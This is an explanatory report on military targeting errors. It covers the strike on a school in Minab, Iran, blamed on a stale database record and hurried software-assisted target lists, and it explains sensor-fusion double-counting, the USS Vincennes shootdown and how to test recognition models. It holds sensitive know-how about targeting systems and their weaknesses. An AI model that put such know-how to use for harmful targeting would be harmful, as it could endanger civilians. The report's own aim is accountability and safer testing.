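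Old imagery cannot be the whole explanation. A picture seven years old in February 2026 would date from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there. Unless the picture was older or too poor to show them, the evidence was on file and reviewers did not recognise it. In the essay *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* (2026), a former intelligence officer who served in the 1999 Kosovo air war suggests, while calling it speculation, that people who had already looked at hundreds of targets in black-and-white satellite pictures found it easier to leave an existing assessment alone.

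### The last days before the strike

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that this left less time to finalise targets (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

Staff entered the Minab site into MSS under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken staff hours in past conflicts, but with MSS much of the work took several minutes. The officials said some people at Central Command relied too much on the software and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this.

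*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform did have built-in alerts that intelligence on some targets was years old, and that commanders who wanted to move quickly set them aside. "It was obviously old info," one source said. Aydogan's account does not identify the platform as MSS. If it was a different program, both reports can be true, because one program could have had the warning while some staff waited for it in another.

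CNN's sources also said that analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat targets before fixed sites. This order makes some sense, because a mobile launcher's last known position may be useless within hours. But it left the records of places like the school largely unchecked.

The civilian-harm team at Central Command could have been another check. Its staff reportedly fell from ten people to one under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Nobody from the team reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners decided not to involve the team. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. A review might not have raised doubts about the school.

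The military also keeps no-strike lists of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian harm, told the Associated Press (AP) that his colleagues knew the list was out of date, and that Hegseth's cuts then stopped work on updating it (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer).

US doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional review in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip this before the opening day of a campaign. Central Command vetted targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that it is unclear whether the command began this formal process.

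### Casualties and the state of the evidence

Airwars, a London-based group that tracks conflicts, estimates that between 157 and 168 people died. The AP reports that Airwars has identified 157 of them: 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school. Iranian state media soon settled on 168, while Iranian officials told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Bloomberg reported nearly 200 deaths in June.

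Aydogan, citing state media, gives 168 children and 14 teachers, which would make 182. AP gives 168 as the total, so someone probably mistook that total for the number of children. The Airwars range is the best documented because it starts from names.

The delay in publishing the Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike is itself an accountability problem. In early December 2026 there was still no sign that the report had been published, although officials had told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for months. In October, people familiar with the plans said the Pentagon intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A later and weaker source, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays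 The Atlantic, still said on 22 November that the causes had not been stated.

Almost everything known about the internal process therefore comes from unnamed officials, including what is known about the 2019 remarks, the later reviews, the alerts and the reliance on MSS. Some of these officials may have wanted to protect their own offices. The evidence for the building's history is stronger because outsiders have examined the satellite images and the website. The New York Times also verified a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the base next door, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks.

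### The database behind the label

MIDB, the authoritative US database for targets, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering information by hand. In 2020, GAO wrote that it had "long-standing deficiencies" and was "unable to meet current needs", according to the June report in the Los Angeles Times. The Pentagon plans to replace it with MARS, a machine-assisted database that will automate more of the work. Both are now in use, but the full move to MARS is years behind schedule.

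The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, two months after the strike. Bloomberg, which saw the non-public document, reports that the doctrine still describes MIDB as the authoritative source and the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. A planner who checks a target against the no-strike list may therefore only be comparing two entries in the same database. If nobody has told the DIA about a new school, it can be missing from the no-strike list and still be listed as a military target.

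According to the doctrine, staffs should share standardised target data and stop relying on local databases, but "no single interoperable solution has emerged". People familiar with the systems told Bloomberg that at least two of the tools analysts use to comment on imagery have historically not been linked to the targeting database, and that this still makes coordination difficult.

Earlier efforts to update outdated data took a lot of work. In the mid-2010s, some of the data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. In 2017 the agencies began to update several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, and the critical ones took more than a year. If "several thousand" means 3,000 and the work took twelve months, 1,000 targets would take four months at the same pace. Before the war with Iran, staff had to assess and approve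 more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's account.

MARS should make updating faster, but it would not have solved the problem of the 2019 remarks unless someone had also connected it to the tool that contained them.

### Competing explanations

Officials first explained the strike as human error. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had looked at whether AI models or other software were to blame, and that officials thought this unlikely. Albergotti (2026) argues in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because software could have compared old and new satellite pictures or searched the internet.

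Bad data can lead to a mistaken strike even without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. According to the former officer's essay, China had told the State Department about the embassy's move a year earlier, but nobody had entered it in the military database. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told Congress that database upkeep had suffered because his workforce was spread thin.

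But Albergotti wrote in March, before Bloomberg reported the 2019 remarks. At least one person had seen what the others missed, so people also failed to pass the information on. People can still be to blame for "human error". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) points out that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

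The evidence for over-reliance on AI is thinner and comes mainly from the unnamed officials in Bloomberg's September report. None of the accounts describes a recognition model that mistook the school for a base. The military label was probably much older than MSS, and a former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the facility had not already been on a target list. Klare mentions an AI-generated list but says it is unclear whether AI played a role in the strike. The software may have moved a wrong record onto the first day's list within minutes, while some of its users believed it had also checked the record.

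A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for detecting faulty intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract specifies. This second point matters more to anyone who writes such a contract, because if the government has a duty on paper but users believe the software performs it, nobody may carry it out.

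A third explanation is that the systems were too poorly connected. A link from the analyst's tool to MIDB might have shown the 2019 remarks to the people who developed the target. But someone would still have had to be responsible for acting on them. If CNN's report is right, people received warnings about old data and went ahead anyway. Better connections would also have spread the false label to more users.

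Other sources put more weight on speed. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement, even where it did not create the faulty intelligence. Lawfare similarly identifies bad data as the likely cause, and warns that AI lets it do harm faster and on a larger scale. The timetable may well explain why nobody caught the error in February 2026, but reviewers had also left the entry unchanged in the preceding years, when they had more time.

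The wrong record is the best supported of these explanations, and the others mostly concern the failure to catch it. If an armed force had slowed its planning and limited its use of AI but left MIDB unchanged, the database would still have listed a school as a military target.

### How quickly records go stale

Suppose each site in a database has a 1 per cent chance of changing its use each year, independently of the other sites, and every record was right when last checked. The chance that a site still has its old use after seven years is 0.99^7, or about 93.2 per cent. A record that nobody has checked for seven years therefore has about a 6.8 per cent chance of being wrong.

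| Years since the last check | Wrong records per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 |
| 7 | 68 |
| 10 | 96 |
| 20 | 182 |

The result depends heavily on the 1 per cent rate, which is an assumption. After seven years, 132 records in 1,000 would be wrong at 2 per cent a year, but only 14 at 0.2 per cent. Many changes also make no difference to whether an attack would be lawful. For example, a barracks that becomes an ammunition depot is still military. If one change in ten turns a military site into a civilian one, the relevant rate is 0.1 per cent a year, and after seven years about seven sites in 1,000 would be civilian but still recorded as military. A small annual rate can therefore still matter when a force plans to hit 1,000 targets in a day, although this is not an estimate for the Iranian target list.

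Checking a record resets its age only if the check uses new evidence. If five people approve each record from the same seven-year-old picture, 68 in 1,000 records are still wrong.

A small staff can also decide where to begin by looking at when each record was last checked. Suppose, at the 1 per cent rate, that 700 of the records were last checked a year ago and the other 300 ten years ago. About 7 of the 700 will be wrong, and about 29 of the 300. If there is time for 300 checks, a random selection will find about 11 errors, while checking the 300 oldest records will find all 29, if the checks are reliable. The staff should also give priority to sites close to homes, schools and clinics, where a mistake would kill the most people.

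### Adding automatic checks

After the strike, Palantir added functions to MSS that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it, one person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies. There are no public figures for how many they caught or missed, or how often they raised a false alarm. In June the Pentagon also introduced a project with AI agents. Its approach resembles one that some targeting experts favour, in which software compares targets with public sites such as Google Maps and sends any discrepancy to a person.

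In a hypothetical set of 1,000 records, 68 are wrong. Checking software that flags 80 per cent of the wrong records, and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the right ones, would flag about 54 wrong records and 47 right ones. Staff would then have 101 records to examine instead of 1,000, which could make the job feasible in the time available. But about 14 wrong records would remain among the 899 without a flag, and people may trust those records more than they did before the check.

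The check also needs evidence that the analysts did not use, because software that relies on the same old pictures will probably miss a new playground. A public map is a separate source, but an enemy could add a false school to it, so a flag should lead to human review rather than automatic removal from the list.

A warning about old data does little to help a hurried commander decide which records to worry about if it appears on a large share of them. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. A firmer rule would block approval of any record past a certain age until someone attaches new evidence or a named officer records a reason for proceeding. This would delay some legitimate targets. Staff under pressure may also be tempted to enter a new date without checking, which is harder if the system takes the date from the new image.

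### Getting a correction to every user

The guard on the training range who notices the car park should be able to mark the record as disputed on the same map that the planners use. The mark would then appear wherever the record does, and the ranking software would leave the target out until the dispute is resolved. If someone had marked the Minab entry as disputed in 2019, the mark would have appeared with it in every later review.

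The office that owns the record then gets a deadline to settle the matter, because otherwise a mistaken or malicious report could block a valid target indefinitely. The office sends up a drone. If it sees cars and visitors, it changes the label, and the system keeps the old entry with its dates so that people can later see what planners knew at the time. If the guard was wrong, the office removes the mark and records why.

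The system must also find every plan that used the old label and withdraw any recommendation that depends on it. This is easy for live maps and much harder for slides, printouts and files sent to allies. Before relying on the network, its builders can change one harmless record and time how long the change takes to reach each user. The live map may show the change within a minute and the planning software the next morning, but somebody will have to telephone the people with printouts.

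## Combining sensor reports without counting one report twice

Software that combines sensor reports needs to track the evidence behind each result, just as a network needs to track which plans relied on a wrong record so that it can withdraw them. Otherwise, the software can count one report twice and make a doubtful label look certain.

### From several reports to one track

Suppose a drone and a ground radar both report a truck driving along a road on the training range. The fusion software must complete four tasks before the truck appears on the map as a single symbol.

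To combine two sensor reports, the system first puts them on the same clock and the same grid. If a radar and a drone both report a truck moving at 15 metres a second, and the radar report is ten seconds older, the two positions will be 150 metres apart even though both are correct. Positions can also differ because a sensor is misaligned. A radar that points one degree off will misplace an object ten kilometres away by about 175 metres. This error recurs in every reading, so taking more readings from the same radar does not help.

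The software then has to decide whether the reports concern the same object. A common method is a gate, which accepts a pair of reports only if the sensors' errors could explain the distance between them. If each sensor typically errs by 10 metres, and the errors are independent, the typical difference is about 14 metres. A gate three times that size accepts pairs up to 42 metres apart. It cannot separate two trucks driving 30 metres apart, but a much narrower gate would sometimes count one truck as two. Some trackers weigh several possible matches instead of choosing the likeliest. This avoids committing suddenly to a wrong match, but still does not establish which truck each report describes.

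Once the software has a match, it merges the positions into an average that gives more precise sensors more weight. The weights depend on each sensor's variance, or average squared error, which is 100 for a sensor that typically errs by 10 metres.

Finally, the track needs an identity, which may come from a recognition model, a radio signal or an analyst. Software can average two conflicting positions but not two conflicting identities, such as "truck" and "missile launcher".

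### How one report becomes three

Fusion software usually expresses an object's identity as a probability. In this invented case, an analyst starts with a 10 per cent chance that the vehicle is a launcher, or odds of 1 to 9. A recognition model then labels it a launcher. The model is nine times as likely to give that label to a launcher as to another vehicle, so the report has a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying the odds by 9 gives 9 to 9, or a 50 per cent chance.

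| Times the software counts the report | Odds | Probability of a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 81 to 9 | 90% |
| 3 | 729 to 9 | 98.8% |

The last row is correct only if the three reports are independent. Suppose the drone unit sends its label straight to the corps, a brigade repeats it in a daily summary, and an ally copies it into a database that the corps also reads. The corps then receives three reports in three formats from three senders, all based on one detection. The drone unit may also get its own label back from the ally and mistake it for confirmation.

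Engineers call counting one report twice "data incest." *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) traces the term to sensor networks and says the problem arises because recipients do not know the layout of the network a report has passed through. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) gives a small example in which one participant's information travels along two paths and is counted twice where the paths meet.

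An exact copy of a report is easy to handle because it adds nothing, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Two drones may film the vehicle from different sides but share a recognition model, and therefore its mistakes. The second label then has a likelihood ratio between 1 and 9. If the ratio is 1.5, the probability rises from 50 to 60 per cent, instead of to 90. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists other hidden connections, such as two sensors that rely on the same map, or a data stream that already contains measurements from another. Builders will seldom know the exact ratio.

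Deleting every report that resembles another is also unsafe. If two people independently saw a launcher, and their reports were as strong as the model's, the correct probability is 90 per cent. A system that stayed at 50 per cent might lead a commander to ignore a real threat.

### The cautious rule and its price

In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a rule for merging estimates when nobody knows how closely their errors are connected. They called it covariance intersection. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) applies it to drones that exchange tracks. For a single dimension, such as distance along a road, it reads:

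1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × (ωx₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/P₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two estimates, P₁ and P₂ are their variances, and x and P are the merged estimate and its variance. The weight ω (omega) lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually chooses it to minimize P. In two or three dimensions, each P becomes a covariance matrix, which also records how errors in different directions are correlated, and 1/P becomes the inverse of that matrix.

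Suppose the drone reports the truck 1,000 metres along the road and the radar reports it at 1,012, each with a variance of 100. If the software assumes that the errors are independent, it adds 1/100 and 1/100 to get 1/50, so the merged variance is 50. The cautious rule multiplies each term by a weight, and the weights add up to one, so the sum is 1/100 and the variance stays at 100. If those weights are equal, both methods estimate the truck's position as 1,006 metres.

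The actual variance of that midpoint is 50 × (1 + ρ), where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors. This correlation is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones.

| Correlation | Actual variance | Variance if software assumes independence | Variance under the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

*Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (2026) showed the same pattern in a simulation with ten runs of 500 samples at each level of correlation. As the correlation rose, fusion that assumed independence became increasingly overconfident, while covariance intersection did not. The simulated errors followed a bell curve, so this result supports the mathematics more than it predicts how real sensors will behave.

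If the drone and the radar really are independent, the cautious rule overstates the uncertainty. It gives a 95 per cent range of about 20 metres either side of the midpoint, when 14 would do. The gap grows with the number of sensors. Ten independent estimates, each with a variance of 100, should merge to a variance of 10, but the cautious rule leaves it at 100. A commander may then send another drone for precision that the existing reports already provide. A wide margin can also let the wrong vehicle through the next gate. In one numerical example, *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) found the rule's error bound "very conservative".

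The rule does better when the sensors have different strengths. If the drone's variances are 100 along the road and 400 across it, and the radar's are the reverse, the cautious rule gives a variance of 160 in both directions. That is better overall than either sensor alone, though the variance would be 80 if the sensors' errors were known to be independent.

This method cannot correct bad inputs. If the radar's stated error is too small, the merged estimate's may be too, and if the two reports concern different trucks, the midpoint may be an empty stretch of road. A similar method works for identity, where the software can average the odds instead of multiplying them. Two databases that both give a probability of 50 per cent then still give 50 per cent when combined.

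*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) attributes the lost precision to not knowing the correlation, and treats the loss as a reason to measure it. In a command network, recording where each report came from is often the easiest way to learn about the correlation. Units can also send only their new measurements instead of a full estimate that includes everything received from others.

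### When a summary comes back as evidence

Language models make copies harder to recognise because they change the wording. Suppose a recognition model marks a vehicle as a "possible launcher". An officer asks a language model for a summary of the day, and the summary drops the word "possible" and mentions "a launcher near the northern road". The officer saves the summary in a shared folder. The next morning, another assistant finds both the detection and the summary there and writes that two sources report a launcher. A search for duplicate text would not catch this.

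*Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024) shows how data incest can arise when language-model agents update their estimates from one another at different times. It also describes information cascades, in which each agent takes the same action as its predecessors regardless of its own observation. Ten agents in agreement may then provide little more evidence than the first few. The analysis uses a simplified chain of agents, but MSS shares some of its features. MSS assistants can search an organisation's documents, and staff may file text the assistants produce among those documents, so an assistant could later draw on earlier AI output. Whether this has happened in MSS is not public.

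Some US intelligence products already reach their readers without human involvement. *'No human hands'* (Freedberg, Breaking Defense, June 2025) reported that the NGA was using AI so routinely that it had adopted a standard label for such products, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said it was important for commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know that no human hands had touched what they were looking at.

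The practice was therefore already established by mid-2025, but how it developed afterward is unclear. In ISS Tracker's undated article *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, an NGA official describes AI that delivers information to analysts within minutes so it can quickly reach decision-makers. This suggests that people still review at least part of the output. The number of fully automatic products and their error rate do not appear to be public.

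The label is a sensible precaution, but according to Whitworth it goes around the product, so it may be lost when a staff officer copies one sentence into a briefing. A reader who knows that a machine made two products also cannot tell from that alone whether both came from the same satellite picture.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

People can double-count reports too, even when the software has merged the data correctly. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's Aegis combat system combined the ship's own radar data with tracks from other ships and recorded them on tape, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew believed.

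Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The tapes showed that Flight 655 had climbed steadily inside its air corridor and that its transponder had sent only a civilian code. When Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key, the aircraft was above 12,000 feet and flying at about 380 knots.

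His crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them. Some recalled it flying at 7,800 feet and about 450 knots. The ship was fighting small Iranian boats at the time, one of its guns had jammed, and a sharp turn had thrown books and equipment off the desks. He decided to fire about seven minutes after the radar first detected the airliner.

The F-14 label probably began as a matching error. An operator selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the airliner, but the zone from which his console accepted transponder replies stayed near the airport. The inquiry concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code he took for an F-14's. The Aegis tapes show no link between this code and the airliner's track. The operator made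 the connection himself and announced it over the ship's internal network.

Another crew member then put the label on the large display, and the ship reported an F-14 to other units. According to General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of Central Command, the officer advising Rogers on air threats accepted the combined reports of two petty officers as confirmation. But one of the two had become convinced after hearing the other's announcement. Several people also remembered an F-14 warning from the ship's signals team, whose operator denied giving one.

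The belief that the aircraft was diving may have grown in the same way. Three others on watch supported the petty officer who reported the falling altitude, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that it was unclear whether they had reached their conclusion independently. The adviser could have seen on his console that the aircraft was climbing, but he told investigators that he had "no reason to doubt" the people reporting to him.

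Some people disagreed, but their doubts had little effect. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of the nearby frigate Sides judged that the aircraft was an airliner. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, writes that the captain did not pass this on because he assumed the Vincennes had better information.

### Two explanations for the reported dive

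The official inquiry pointed to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously make the evidence fit what they expect. It also said someone might have confused range with altitude. It found that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. The US Department of Defense report adds that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

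A later explanation is that the airliner's original track number was reassigned to another aircraft. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, while the Sides labelled it 4131. Aegis correctly matched both numbers to one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Dotterway (1992) argues that 4474 then went to a US Navy A-6 attack jet more than 100 nautical miles away. In Rogers's account, he asked what 4474 was doing, and an operator entered the number and read out the data for the jet, which was descending. The crew had received no alert that the airliner's number had changed.

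Cox, who directed the Navy's history office, presents this version as fact. The official timeline gives it some support, showing that 4474 reappeared as a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman and that someone on the Vincennes selected that track for five seconds. The inquiry's opinion was that no track mix-up occurred, but that opinion covers only whether two aircraft had shared the number 4131, so someone could still have looked up 4474 by mistake.

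Dotterway's account calls for caution, however, because she relied partly on interviews with Rogers, who had an interest in the outcome. Her statistical evidence is also weak, because she removed the recollections close to the recorded flight path before finding that the rest described a descent. The timing is another problem. In the official timeline, 4474 seems to have left the system by 06:53:45 GMT, while the chairman places the reports of falling altitude that reached Rogers just after that. The wrong number may have started the belief in a dive, but it probably cannot explain every later report of one. It also does not explain the F-14 label, which the crew had already accepted by then.

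### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor should first check that the system keeps source tags when it merges reports. Each original detection needs an identifying number that stays with every copy, translation and summary, and each merged track should list the detections behind it. The simplest test is to send one invented report through three routes. If the probability rises from 50 to 98.8 per cent, the system has failed. Text without a traceable source can still be useful to a reader, but the system should not use it to change the probability.

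Allies may object that such tags expose secret sources. An anonymous number may often be enough, because it shows that two reports share an origin without revealing the origin.

The record should also include old track names. *A Novel Probabilistic V2X Data Fusion Framework for Cooperative Perception* (2022) describes a design for road vehicles where each track carries a list of the names that other stations use for it. A command network could keep retired numbers in such a list and warn anyone who types one in. An assessor can test this by merging two tracks during an exercise and asking an operator to look up the old number.

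Confidence figures should be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the system is right. If the software gives each of 100 vehicles a 90 per cent probability of being a launcher, about 90 should be launchers. To test position estimates, an assessor can put a satellite-navigation receiver on a truck and divide the average squared error of the estimates by the variance that the software reported. The result should be about 1 along each axis. If the average squared error is 100 and the reported variance is 50, the result is 2, and the system is overconfident.

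Nobody knows the truck's true position during operations, but the software can compare each new report with the position it predicted. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends treating persistent deviations as a sign that the designers have overlooked a correlation, a timing error or a source of noise.

The display should also show when sources disagree. A user who sees only "launcher, 70 per cent" cannot tell whether all the sources moderately support that identification or one of them strongly indicates a school bus. Showing every small difference would clutter the map, so the display should give priority to disagreements that could change a decision, such as whether a vehicle is civilian or military, or whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. On the Vincennes, the large screens could not show live altitude, and the chairman recommended looking into a way to mark aircraft as ascending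 or descending.

Other units also need a way to attach an objection to a shared track. To test this, the assessor can give one ship or headquarters evidence that contradicts the track's label, then measure how long the objection takes to reach the screen of the person who approves the shot.

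## Testing what the models recognise and recommend

Fusion software can weigh a "launcher" label correctly only if testers have measured how often the recognition model applies that label to launchers and how often it mislabels other vehicles as launchers. Those rates apply only to conditions like the ones in the tests.

Recommendations need to be tested separately from recognition. Testers can check recognition against an answer key, because an object in a picture either was a launcher or was not. They seldom have an answer key for plans, because nobody finds out how the rejected plans would have turned out, so they have to rely on expert opinion or simulation. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. Good results often do not carry over either, so software can rank options badly even when the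 model that feeds it finds every truck on the test range.

### Why a model fails in new conditions

Training adjusts a recognition model until its labels match the ones people gave the same images, and the model can learn to rely on anything in those images that improves the match. Suppose the range office photographs practice launchers on sand in the early morning and trucks on tarmac at noon. The model may then learn to separate sand from tarmac, or long shadows from short ones. It will do well on more pictures from the same collection but fail when a launcher drives onto a road. A change of viewpoint can also make it fail, because a launcher that shows wheels and a raised tube from the side looks like little more than a rectangle from directly above.

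In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a failure of this kind. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that an experimental program performed well on data from one sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which was used to search for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right maybe 25 per cent of the time, while its confidence was 90 per cent.

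This is one official's summary of one test, and the article gives no sample size. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed at once, so the result cannot show which caused the fall. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", which goes further than Simpson's description.

Simpson blamed the training data, and more varied data would probably have helped. Developers of driverless cars can go out and collect it, but armed forces often can't. They may have a great deal of overhead imagery of a foreign missile but very few pictures from any other angle. Some developers therefore generate artificial images from real ones to fill in the missing angles, but these are only as accurate as the developers' knowledge of what the object looks like from there. If testers use artificial images from the same source, the model can pass despite having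 learned the developers' mistakes, so the final test needs real pictures.

### Why confidence stays high when accuracy falls

A typical recognition model gives a score to each label it knows, and then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With only two labels, launcher and truck, a common formula is:

P(launcher) = e^L / (e^L + e^T)

L and T are the two scores, and e is about 2.718. If a clear picture scores 12.2 for launcher and 10.0 for truck, the formula gives a 90 per cent probability of a launcher. In a snowstorm the scores might drop to 3.2 and 1.0. Neither label fits well any more, but the difference between the scores is still 2.2, so the display still shows 90 per cent.

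The model's confidence percentage compares the known labels with one another. It does not measure whether the picture resembles anything in the training data, so a model whose only labels are "launcher" and "truck" must label a water tank on wheels as one or the other. Training can make the problem worse because it often keeps rewarding a wider gap between the scores after the label is already right.

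Developers can correct some of this overconfidence with images they kept out of training. If the model is right on only 75 of every 100 labels that it marks as 90 per cent, they can shrink the gaps between its scores for the possible labels until its stated confidence matches its accuracy. The correction works for conditions like those in the images and may fail in others. With the accuracy that Simpson described, an officer who saw 100 detections marked as 90 per cent would expect about 10 mistakes but get about 75 mistakes.

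A better design adds a separate check for images unlike the training data and lets the software label an object "unknown". Testers can then run it on objects that were not in the training data and count how often it uses that label. Every "unknown" goes back to an analyst, so a check that produces too many of them saves little work.

### What the Maven figures measure

Published accuracy figures for Project Maven are hard to compare because "accuracy" can mean several things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Katrina Manson's book, reports that in the early years special operators in Somalia found the software useless and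 disconnected it, and that more than half of its detections were wrong even after improvements.

Both figures could be right. Suppose a drone films 1,000 patches of ground, 50 of which contain a vehicle, and the model classifies 80 per cent of each kind of patch correctly. It finds 40 of the 50 vehicles but also marks a vehicle on 190 of the 950 empty patches. Of the 230 detections the operator sees, 190 (83 per cent) are false. This happens even with a fairly good model when the objects are rare, so a test report needs to give at least the share of real objects that the model found and the share of its detections that were correct.

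In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that in early 2022 the AI was not suited to the new conditions in Ukraine, including snow and tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The models then began to detect objects.

The most quoted figures come from Bloomberg's reporting in 2024. York (2024), in *NYT*, relays that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven was closer to 60 per cent and fell to 30 per cent in snow. Military Times reports more broadly that Maven identifies "objects" at roughly 60 per cent and drops below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. It is safer to read these as figures for tanks, because York's wording is narrower and closer in time to the original.

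York gives no figure for how the soldiers did in snow, so Maven's 30 per cent there can't fairly be compared with the soldiers' 84. Snow may have made the pictures harder for both. Neither account mentions false alarms or the number of images. Military Times was still using the figures in March 2026, although developers had been retraining Maven's models for years. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how the current models perform, which could be better or worse.

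A model that scores below a human analyst can still help, because the two may miss different objects. Kraus describes a live US raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. It therefore makes sense to test analysts alone, the model alone and the two together on the same footage. Together they could score higher than either does alone, or lower than the analysts alone if the model's false detections distract them.

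Opponents also try not to be seen. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because all of them are camouflaged. An average over many conditions is misleading when an opponent can influence the conditions. Suppose a model is 97 per cent accurate in nine conditions and 30 per cent accurate in the tenth. Its average is about 90 per cent, but commanders should plan on 30 if the opponent can bring about the tenth condition. Testers should report the worst result beside the average, and a team independent of the developer should search for the conditions that produce it.

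### How software ranks options

Ranking software uses estimates to score options, then sorts them by score. For example, a base might have one interceptor left when its radar shows two incoming tracks. For each track, the software would multiply the chance that it is hostile, the damage it would do, and the chance of stopping it.

| Track | Chance hostile | Damage | Chance of interception | Score |
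|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 5 | 0.7 | 3.15 |
| B | 0.5 | 10 | 0.6 | 3.00 |
| B after a new report | 0.55 | 10 | 0.6 | 3.30 |

The score is the damage that the interceptor is expected to prevent. A scores higher at first, but a rise of five percentage points in B's chance of being hostile is enough to put B ahead, because the order changes at 52.5 per cent. Testers would need about 400 cases to measure a probability near 50 per cent to within five points either way, so the base may well not know whether B's chance is above or below 52.5 per cent.

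A list that shows only "1. Track A, 2. Track B" hides all this. The display could mark the two as nearly tied and add that the answer depends on the identity of B, so that the officer knows what to ask about in the remaining seconds. Overconfidence in recognition also inflates the score. If the 0.9 confidence in recognising A should be 0.25, A's score falls from 3.15 to less than 0.9.

The formula also leaves out the harm of shooting down something harmless, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Suppose this counts as damage of 10. For each track, the software now subtracts 10 times the chance that the track is harmless times the chance of hitting it. A's score becomes 3.15 − 0.7, or 2.45. B's becomes 3.0 − 3.0, or zero, and rises only to 0.6 after the new report. A now stays well ahead both before and after the report.

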